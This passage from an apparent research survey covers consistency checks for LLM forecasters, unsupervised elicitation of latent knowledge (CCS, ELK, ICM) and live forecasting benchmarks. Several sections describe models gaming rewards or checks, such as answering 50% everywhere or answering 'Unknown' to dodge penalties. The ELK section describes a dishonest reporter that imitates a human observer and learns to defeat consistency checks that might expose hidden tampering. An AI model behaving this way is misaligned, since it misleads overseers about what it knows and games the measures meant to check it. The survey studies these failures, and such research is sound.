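Every version became more consistent on the checks it used. But correcting with negation more than doubled the violations of the conditional check, raised the average violation across all ten checks by half, and made the forecasts less accurate. The paraphrase and expected-evidence versions were somewhat more accurate than the base model. The team had predicted that correcting with expected evidence would help generally, because it adjusts a forecast for related events that might affect it. They found the evidence for this unclear and saw no reliable improvement in accuracy overall.

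A later result suggests why negation may have made forecasts less accurate. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 about events and their opposites, its Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and a worse 0.176 on the opposites. A coherent forecaster would get the same score on both, because they concern the same events. If GPT-4o-mini was also worse at negated questions, giving both forecasts equal weight mixed a worse forecast into a better one.

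### Consistency as a target

Paleka and colleagues warn that training a model for consistency could run into Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people or systems optimize for it. Even if consistency is a useful sign of accuracy in other models, it may be a poor one in models trained for it. In a small example, the negation version of ArbitrageForecaster improved its score on the negation check by almost 90% while its accuracy got worse. A model in training could go further and answer 50% to every question, which would pass the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks.

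They suggest two defenses. A trainer could pick checks at random for each question, so that the model can't learn to pass just a few specific checks. Or a second model could search for questions likely to make the first contradict itself. Both would make it harder to pass the checks with a narrow trick, but neither would detect a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with each other but based on no knowledge of the events.

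Rewarding consistency could also discourage a model from using evidence. Andrews and Sarkar varied what they told GPT-OSS-120B before asking about a stock's next daily return. Telling it how often past returns had fallen in each range made its forecasts more coherent. Telling it the company's name made them less coherent, and adding a current news headline about the company made them much less coherent, so someone who chose prompts by consistency alone would leave out the news.

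One reason to still include consistency in training is that outcomes are slow and noisy, so a reward based on them can penalize good reasoning. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes rewarding consistent reasoning as well as correct predictions. Andrews likewise recommends supplementing other training signals with a penalty for incoherence.

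### A supervisor that reads the reasoning

Yuan and colleagues combined the two signals. They argue that the numbers alone don't show which of two contradictory forecasts to trust, but the reasoning behind them might. In the election example, one forecast may rest on recent polls and the other on the economy, and a reader who sees both arguments can weigh them.

Their method has three stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a cluster of questions related to the original. One asks about the opposite event. Others list alternative outcomes, exactly one of which must occur, or form a chain in which each event implies the next. The average cluster has about seven questions, including the original.
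2. GPT-5.1 searches the news and forecasts each question separately. It records a probability, a short explanation, reasons for and against, and the main uncertainties.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, acts as supervisor. It reads all the questions, probabilities and reasoning in the cluster, and answers "yes" or "no" to one question at a time. The probability it assigns to "yes", relative to "no", becomes the corrected forecast.

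A language model checked the logic of the generated questions, and the team reviewed 150 of the approved sets by hand without finding a mistake.

The team trained the supervisor to minimize a loss with three parts of almost equal weight:

$$L = 0.33\,L_{\text{Brier}} + 0.34\,L_{\text{change}} + 0.33\,L_{\text{contradiction}}$$

The first part is the Brier score on the original questions, whose outcomes were known. The second is the average squared change from GPT-5.1's forecasts, which discourages large corrections. The third penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 100% when they should, and chains in which a narrower event gets a higher probability than a broader one.

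The outcome can favor a different repair from the one that logic alone would suggest. Suppose GPT-5.1 gave 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, and the event happened. Three possible answers from the supervisor would have these losses:

| Supervisor's forecasts | Brier | Change | Contradiction | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.066 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.086 |
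| 70% and 30% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.047 |

The even split removes the contradiction but has a higher loss than leaving it in place. The option with the lowest loss of the three also removes the contradiction, but it does so by moving toward the actual outcome. The supervisor doesn't know the outcome when it answers, so to do well over many questions it has to learn which kinds of argument tend to be right.

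The questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly publishes questions about future events. Yuan and colleagues trained the supervisor on questions that had resolved before March 2026 and tested it on 1,587 questions published between May and July. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Contradictions between events and their opposites fell by 89%, those among alternative outcomes by 90% and those in chains by 83%. All these changes were statistically significant.

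### Where the accuracy came from

Yuan and colleagues also tried simpler corrections and versions of their method with one part removed. The table shows the change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. "Projection" means moving each cluster to the nearest coherent set of forecasts, as in the geometric argument above.

| Method | Brier score | Opposites | Alternatives | Chains |
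|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −89% | −90% | −83% |
| Trained without the contradiction penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −67% | −37% |
| Trained on ten forecasts of the same question | −8.9% | −72% | −57% | −50% |
| Average of ten forecasts, with no supervisor | −6.6% | −76% | −21% | −53% |
| GPT-5.1 as supervisor, with no extra training | −5.8% | −22% | −19% | −2% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% | −100% |
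| Trained without the written reasoning | −2.7% | −85% | −87% | −79% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the numbers consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% | −100% |

Projection uses no outcomes and no training, so its 2.8% improvement is the clearest case of accuracy gained from logic alone. The gain is small, and the theorem didn't guarantee it, because the theorem covers the total error over a whole cluster and the team measured accuracy only on the original question. Asking that question ten times and averaging the answers improved accuracy by 6.6% without using logic. Averaging may also explain the gain from ArbitrageForecaster's paraphrase version. After four rounds, that version returns a weighted average, on a log-odds scale, of forecasts for five wordings of one question.

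The written reasoning improved accuracy much more than the logical rules did. Without it, the trained supervisor removed most of the contradictions but gained only 2.7% in accuracy, significantly less than the full method. Removing the contradiction penalty didn't reduce accuracy, and the difference between 9.3% and 9.7% is well within chance. The related questions made no clear difference to accuracy either, since a supervisor that read ten forecasts of the same question did about as well. The penalty and the related questions did make the forecasts more consistent, which helps anyone who bases a decision on several of them at once.

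In two runs where GPT-5.1 revised its own forecasts, removing more contradictions did not make the forecasts more accurate. In one run, the model was given the questions, the probabilities and a list of rules to satisfy, but not the reasoning. It removed every contradiction, and its accuracy got worse. In the other, it was given the reasoning but no rules, and its accuracy improved by 5.8%, although it left about 80% of the contradictions between opposites and nearly all of those in chains.

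Every trained version learned from real outcomes, so the 9.3% gain isn't evidence that a model can become more accurate without an answer key. GPT-5.1's 5.8% gain suggests that part of the improvement doesn't depend on training with outcomes, but GPT-5.1 and the trained supervisor are different models, and the gap between their results could be due to chance. Training a supervisor on the reasoning and the contradiction penalty, without outcomes, would be a more direct test, but the team didn't report one.

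### Contradictions that fall without being a target

If general forecasting skill makes a model both more accurate and more consistent, training for accuracy alone should remove some contradictions. Contradictions fell by 37% to 67% in Yuan and colleagues' version without the contradiction penalty, which fits this prediction. But its supervisor saw the related questions together, which makes contradictions easier to avoid.

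Chandak and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because their model answered each question alone and got no reward for consistency. It named the most likely answer to a question and gave a probability $q$ that this answer was right. The reward was

$$1 + \big[1-(1-q)^2\big] \ \text{ if the answer was right}, \qquad -q^2 \ \text{ if it was wrong}$$

A reward based on outcomes can also teach a model unhelpful habits. Without the extra 1 for a right answer, the reward is a form of the Brier score, and a correct answer given with 10% confidence earns only 0.19. Models trained that way answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, which earns roughly zero and avoids any penalty. Adding the 1 reduced this to about 4%.

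Training for accuracy reduced the model's average arbitrage violation by 15%, but the effect varied by check. Violations fell by 75% on the "and" check and by 67% on the consequence check, but rose on the negation check. Nearly all of the 54,000 training questions were open-ended, and only about 2,000 were yes-or-no questions, so the model had little practice with the kind used in the checks.

These experiments suggest that consistency mostly accompanies accuracy instead of causing it. Better evidence and reasoning can improve both, but forcing the probabilities to be consistent has had small or mixed effects on accuracy. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees only that some correction lowers the total error, possibly by a tiny amount. For someone who can't wait for outcomes, averaging repeated forecasts or having a model review the reasoning behind them looks more promising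 than correcting the probabilities alone. However, the evidence for both methods comes mainly from one model, GPT-5.1, on one benchmark.

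## Looking for what a model believes by consistency alone

Consistency can also be used to get answers out of a model. A language model may give a false answer even when it has the information to give a true one, because its training rewards it for imitating human text, including misconceptions, or for winning human approval. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched a model's internal workings, rather than its output, for a signal that is consistent in the way truth should be. If the signal marks a statement as true, it should mark the opposite as false. The method only needs internal information that separates true statements from false ones, so it doesn't depend on whether language models have beliefs, which researchers dispute.

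### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns and colleagues called their method Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS. It has four steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of them is right.
2. Run both texts through the model and record its activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be which word comes last.
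4. Train a probe, a small formula that turns the activations $\phi(x)$ of a text $x$ into a probability that the text is true. The language model itself doesn't change.

The probe is $p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi(x) + b)$. It takes a weighted sum of the activations, and the function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the weights $\theta$ and the constant $b$ without using any correct answers. If $p^+$ is the probability for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ the probability for the "No" text, training minimizes the average of

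$$\underbrace{\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p^+,\, p^-\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term applies the negation rule. A probe that assigns 50% to every statement would satisfy this term, so the confidence term penalizes a pair unless one of its probabilities is close to zero.

| "Yes" text | "No" text | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
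|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have opposite answers, but both have a perfect score. A probe that gets every question wrong can therefore score as well as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues tried both readings of each probe on the test questions and reported the better accuracy, which requires an answer key. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could show which reading is correct without one.

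The models they used are now outdated. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of that gap. The team also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with incorrectly answered questions. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when asked directly, while CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is consistent with the probe detecting something other than the answer the model is about to give, but the result comes from a single model because most of the others weren't misled.

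### Why other features pass the same test

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy their two conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy them. If a rule $h$ assigns 1 or 0 to each question, and the probe outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$, then the consistency term is $[h - (1-(1-h))]^2 = 0$. The confidence term is also zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero. The rule could be "the correct answer is yes", "the question has an even number of letters" or the result of a coin flip. For 20 questions there are $2^{20}$ such rules, more than a million, and all of them get a perfect score even though only one matches the truth on every question.

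A second theorem covers probes with imperfect scores. Replacing $p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$ on any set of questions flips the answers to those questions but doesn't change the consistency term. The confidence term also stays the same if it treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, a correction that Farquhar and colleagues made to the original formula.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but training may not find them. A weighted sum of activations can't express every possible rule, and truth might be the easiest rule for training to find. Farquhar and colleagues therefore planted other features to see what the probes would pick up.

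In one experiment, researchers asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether movie reviews were positive or negative. They ended each prompt with the word "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. They trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting values, and a substantial number of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

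Real data rarely contain such an odd feature, so the team next added an opinion to the prompt. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on movie reviews whose answers everyone copies, and randomly included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did badly at predicting whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the label at the end. Either way, the probes hadn't found the model's information about the review.

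In a subtler version, the prompt didn't give Alice's opinion on the text in question. It only showed that Alice gets the topic wrong whenever a text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, though they did well on other topics. Principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, two standard methods of finding patterns in data, mostly stayed accurate.

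PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most and uses no consistency rule. Yet its answers matched those of CCS more often than the answers of two independent methods with the same accuracy would. Farquhar and colleagues also cite an analysis of the original results in which PCA was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. So CCS's accuracy probably came mostly from the paired texts, with little contribution from the consistency rule.

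Farquhar and colleagues doubt one possible defense of CCS, that a model contains only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. They expect stricter consistency rules to exclude features like "Banana" and "Shed" but not features for these beliefs, which can follow the same rules as the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a repair that sorts the activations into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average. This should help when a distracting feature splits the data into clear groups, but it doesn't give a general way to tell the model's own view from that of someone it can imitate.

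### A reporter that imitates a human observer

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, an older report from the Alignment Research Center (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), describes the same difficulty using a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. The researchers want to train a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

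People can train the reporter only on situations simple enough for them to know the answer, and two very different reporters would do perfectly on those. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. The two disagree only when the video would fool a person, which is when the answer matters most.

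The human simulator's answers can be as coherent as the direct translator's, because they describe the world as one person would see it. Farquhar and colleagues' proof also covers this case. If $h$ stands for "a human observer would say yes", the CCS loss is zero.

Christiano and colleagues consider whether comparing many situations could expose the human simulator. A checker might find two nearly identical situations where the tampering is obvious in one and hidden in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case would look suspicious.

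The second example uses probabilities. Suppose that when the AI accesses the computer's memory in a certain way, there is a 49% chance that this disables the camera and a separate 1% chance that the vault stops the thief. The diamond then looks safe about half the time. A person who doesn't know the effect of the memory access thinks that tampering and a successful defense each have a 1% chance. If the diamond looks safe, one of the two must have happened, so this person gives each about a 50% chance and thinks it very unlikely that both did.

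| Average probability, given the memory access | Tampering | Diamond really safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 0.5% | about 6% |

The human simulator's two explanations occur together far less often than independent events would. A checker could penalize this pattern without knowing what happened to the diamond in any single case.

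But a dishonest reporter could learn to beat such checks. It could start with the human simulator's answers, search for combinations that a checker would find suspicious, and adjust the answers to hide the pattern. Christiano and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to work:

- Some way to cheat probably always exists. If it didn't, consistency would be enough to determine the truth. In practice, people often choose between consistent stories by preferring simple ones of a kind that has worked before.
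- Cheating may take less computation than honesty. The cost of cheating depends mostly on how complicated the human's picture of the world is, while an honest reporter has to translate from the predictor, which could be a trillion times larger. Training that favors cheap computation would then favor the cheat.

They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still make honesty the easier option. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* responds to a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more by describing another way to cheat. The reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one possible world that fits the video, and describes it. Its answers would be varied and free of contradictions, but they might describe the wrong world.

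In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining *why* a reporter is consistent. A direct translator is consistent because the predictor already contains the right relationships, for instance that dropped objects fall, while a human simulator is consistent because it searches for a story that fits the video. The distinction makes sense intuitively, but the researchers couldn't yet define a "reason" precisely enough to train on it.

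### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which applies a richer idea of consistency to a model's predictions instead of its activations. ICM searches for a set of true-or-false labels that contain few contradictions and are *mutually predictable*, meaning that the model can predict each label from all the others.

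One of their examples shows what the second condition adds. The model has to label four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

Logically, statements 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can 3 and 4. If exactly one statement in each pair is true, four sets of labels are possible. Mutual predictability favors the two sets in which both pairs follow the same idea of harmlessness. These two sets have opposite labels, and the pretrained model's probabilities favor the one in which statements 2 and 4 are true. The CCS loss doesn't distinguish between them.

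For a set of labeled examples $D$, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labeled examples}) - I(D)$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, $P$ is the model's probability for that label, $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
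2. It picks another example, or one it has already labeled, and chooses the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent alternatives for that pair and keeps the best.
4. It accepts the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $d$, it accepts the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and gradually falls. A drop of 2 points has an 82% chance of acceptance at a temperature of 10 and a 14% chance at a temperature of 1. This lets the search escape from a poor start and then settle down.

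Wen and colleagues then trained the model on its own labels. They tested it on math solutions, answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and pairs of chatbot replies. They also gave it pairs of blog posts and asked which author was male, a task on which language models are much better than people. The table compares models trained on different labels. The reference labels come from the answer key, except for the chatbot replies, where each label is one human annotator's judgment.

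| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Better chatbot reply (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

ICM came within about one point of the answer key on three tasks and beat the human labels on the fourth. On the blog posts, human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so ICM recovered an ability that human labels would have missed. The public benchmarks may have been in the models' training data, which could inflate the results.

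The team also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies and trained an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4 with a reward model built from those labels. Another Anthropic reward model scored this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on math and code.

The logical rules mattered less than mutual predictability. Removing them made results only moderately worse on the misconceptions task, but on the chatbot replies the search then nearly always gave every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless.

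ICM can only find concepts that are already *salient* (prominent) to the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The model judges poems by other standards, and nothing in the unlabeled examples indicated that the sun mattered. Anthropic's summary of the work adds that ICM can't handle long inputs, because many labeled examples have to fit into one prompt.

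### What coherence contributes, and whose view it finds

Some of ICM's success comes simply from showing the model what kind of task it faces. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports that examples with *random* labels, which contain no information about the right answers, recover 53% to 93% of the gap between showing a model no examples and showing it many correctly labeled ones. The same post finds that unsupervised training falls behind training on correct labels when the training set grows from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. With that many examples, correct labels can teach the model something new, whereas its own labels mostly bring out what it had already learned.

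Coherence still seems to help. When Wen and colleagues randomly flipped correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, the flipped set worked substantially worse. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) finds the same when the goal is to reproduce the opinions of particular groups. On a survey of global opinion, ICM's labels led to 71.7% accuracy and the real answers to 71.2%, while equally accurate but less coherent labels did worse. The benefit was large for Turkey and Jordan but not significant for Nigeria or Russia, and results for Brazil got worse.

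This success also supports Farquhar and colleagues' objection. If the same search can recover the opinions of groups that disagree, coherence alone doesn't show whether the labels describe the world or somebody's view of it. The problem is even harder when people dispute the standard itself. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei use ICM for moral judgments in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* because competing moral frameworks make an answer key hard to construct. A coherent set of moral labels could reflect any of those frameworks.

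*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model gives to a whole set of answers, so the most coherent set is the one with the shortest description under the model. Coherence is a good guide to the truth to the extent that the model's training data are. For example, a model trained only on physics texts from 1880 would presumably give high joint probability to answers that assume the aether exists, even though they are wrong.

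### Harder tests in 2026

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy because truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer that the model can give. They built data sets without these advantages and tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on them. In place of ICM, they used a related method that takes less compute and labels examples repeatedly, using its previous labels as a guide each time. According to Anthropic, this method's labels are often about as accurate as ICM's.

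The first test added distracting features to math solutions. When the prompt included a character who agreed with one of the solutions at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the methods judged whether political statements were factually correct. Every method except one, which combined many PCA probes, produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts, even though the prompt asked about the facts.

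Rare threats were also difficult to detect. The methods trained on computer commands, 99% or 100% of which were safe, and then had to rank safe commands above malicious ones. Methods that learned from the unlabeled commands ranked the safe command first in at most 75% of pairs, compared with 50% for a random ranking. A probe trained on easy, labeled questions about which of two numbers is larger reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

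The third challenge concerns questions the model can't answer. Canavan and colleagues give "fuzzy conceptual research questions" as an example. A good method would be unsure about these. To test this, the team mixed math solutions with political claims about what ought to happen, which have no agreed answer. Every unsupervised method was about as confident on the political claims as on the math.

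To fix these failures, Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes and adding some easy examples with known answers. Each helped in some cases, but neither worked reliably. They didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, as ICM does in its main experiments, and those might work better. They could measure the failures only because they had an answer key. Without one, labels that tracked political leaning would look as coherent as labels that tracked the truth, and the failure could go unnoticed until it did serious harm.

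## Live benchmarks that wait for events to happen

A live benchmark collects a model's forecasts of future events and scores them once the outcomes are known. The model can't have memorized the outcomes from its training data because they hadn't happened yet, but it can still score well through luck, bad reasoning or copying other people's forecasts.

The best-known live benchmark is ForecastBench, which Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name.

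### Questions, deadlines and human forecasters

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. *Market questions*, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from forecasting sites like Metaculus and betting markets like Polymarket. Software creates *dataset questions* by filling in a template from a regularly updated series of numbers, such as stock prices or counts of protests. A typical one is whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. Forecasters answer most dataset questions for several dates, from a week to ten years away.

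Karger and colleagues designed each round so that all forecasters answer by the same deadline:

1. Ten days before the deadline, their software draws the questions and records the current market price or data value for each.
2. In rounds with human forecasters, people receive 200 of the questions and have several days to answer.
3. AI teams receive their questions 24 hours before the deadline. The first rounds had 1,000 questions, too many for people to answer by hand in a day, so a team would struggle to pass off human forecasts as a model's.
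4. After the deadline, the software looks up outcomes every night and updates the scores.

The original design gave forecasts on unresolved market questions a provisional score, equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the previous day's market price. This produced results sooner, but it penalized forecasters who knew better than the market. A forecast of 90% against a market price of 60% received a provisional penalty of 0.09, even if the event later happened.

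The human forecasts date from July 2024. The team recruited 500 members of the public, who each spent about an hour on 20 questions, and 39 *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of forecasting geopolitical events. The superforecasters had nine days, and about halfway through they could see and discuss one another's forecasts. For each question, the team used the median answer of each group, so the models were compared with a group's combined forecast rather than one expert's.

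### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A Brier score of 0.10 may be excellent on hard questions and poor on easy ones. This makes it hard to compare models released at different times, because a model released in 2026 can't answer the 2024 questions live. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) therefore introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score.

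For market questions, the market's own error measures the difficulty. If $f$ is the forecast, $m$ the market price on the day of the deadline and $y$ the outcome, the adjusted score is the average of

$$(f-y)^2 - (m-y)^2$$

Suppose one forecaster has a Brier score of 0.12 on questions where the market scored 0.15, and another has 0.10 on questions where the market scored 0.08. The second has the better raw score, but the first beat the market by 0.03 while the second lost to it by 0.02.

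Dataset questions have no market price, so the team estimates difficulty from the forecasters' results with a statistical model:

$$(f_{iq}-y_q)^2 = a_i + d_q + \text{noise}$$

Here $a_i$ is the typical error of forecaster $i$ and $d_q$ is the difficulty of question $q$. Forecasters who share no questions can still be compared through other forecasters. If the superforecasters beat an old model by 0.03 in 2024, and a new system beats that model by 0.03 a year later, the method rates the new system and the superforecasters as equal.

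The comparison is reliable only if the links are. An old model may get worse at forecasting as its knowledge goes out of date, which would cause the method to overestimate the difficulty of newer questions and overrate the new system. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous forum writer, the team limits this error by no longer using a model to estimate difficulty once it is more than a year past its training cutoff. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in the ranking falls when forecasters share few questions. They also wait 50 days before ranking a new model, because earlier rankings are too unstable.

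Since March 2026 the ForecastBench leaderboard has converted its scores to a "Brier Index", $100(1-\sqrt{B})$, where $B$ is the adjusted Brier score put back on the usual scale. Always saying 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect forecasts give 100. On a single question, the index depends on the distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. When a reader pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, agreed that the index isn't a proper score but said the ranking is unaffected. That is because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

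### From 2024 to late 2026

The first results, now outdated, are Brier scores on the 200 questions that people also answered. The overall score weights the two kinds of question equally.

| Forecaster, July 2024 | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
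| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without them | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Models did worse still on questions that combined two events, such as whether both would happen. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.130. When Karger and colleagues combined the superforecasters' separate forecasts as if the events were unrelated, the result scored 0.076.

By October 2025, GPT-4.5 had an adjusted score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters, and the public's median had dropped from second place to 22nd. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and expected models to catch up with superforecasters in November 2026. A later estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* was May 2027.

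In July 2026, earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, far too high to rule out equal accuracy. The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Such results can't prove equal accuracy, because the test could easily miss a small difference.

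Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems were being compared with two-year-old forecasts from people who had worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions. The complaint about the forecasts' age is fair, and the institute had already listed it as a caveat and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The complaint about working alone is only partly right, because the superforecasters had a group stage.

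Metaculus tournaments avoid the problem of old human forecasts by having a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions in the same season. The table gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

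| Season | Bot team's score | Significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. But two benchmarks with different questions and different human forecasters now give similar results, so the old human baseline is unlikely to explain the AI systems' success on ForecastBench. As of late 2026, the best AI systems are about as accurate as elite human forecasters on questions of this kind. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, makes the slightly stronger claim that they "equal or beat" top humans.

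It is less clear how far this skill extends. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes the benchmarks for including questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. Results on these may be a poor guide to how well AI makes the forecasts that people need for important decisions. About a year before Alexander wrote, the institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, and experts Alexander consulted thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these. Forecasts about AI have been poor too. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and in September it did. One surprise is weak evidence, but Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

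### FutureX and Prophet Arena

FutureX and Prophet Arena, both from 2025, also wait for real outcomes, but they measure different skills. FutureX tests agents that search the live web, so a low score may come from poor research or poor judgment. Prophet Arena, the benchmark behind *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, supplies the models with news and market information. This separates judgment from research but makes the task easier by removing search, which *AIA Forecaster* describes as arguably the most important part of forecasting.

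Neither test can be repeated exactly, because the information on the web keeps changing. A developer who changes an agent has to test it on new events, and then can't be sure whether a better score comes from a better agent or easier questions.

### Questions that AI writes and resolves

Live benchmarks need a steady supply of new questions. ForecastBench gets many of its questions from templates, which make questions easy to produce but repetitive. Writing varied questions by hand is slow, and so is finding out what happened. In a study by the company FutureSearch, an expert with AI help took an average of 13 minutes to resolve one question. At that rate, the study's 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours.

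Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, gave both jobs to AI agents:

1. They started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and an agent with web access proposed up to seven rough questions from each.
2. Another agent made each question precise by adding a deadline and rules for resolution. This produced 14,073 questions.
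3. Further agents checked whether each question was interesting, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically. Only questions with the top rating on all three passed. After the team removed duplicates, 1,499 remained.
4. Other agents gathered evidence in late October 2025, and language models used it to forecast events up to the end of December.
5. In January 2026, three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each outcome. They disagreed on 131 questions, which went to a fourth agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5.

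Without web access, the models writing the questions proposed some that sounded sensible but were already out of date, such as whether a space mission would launch in 2025 when its operators had postponed it to 2026.

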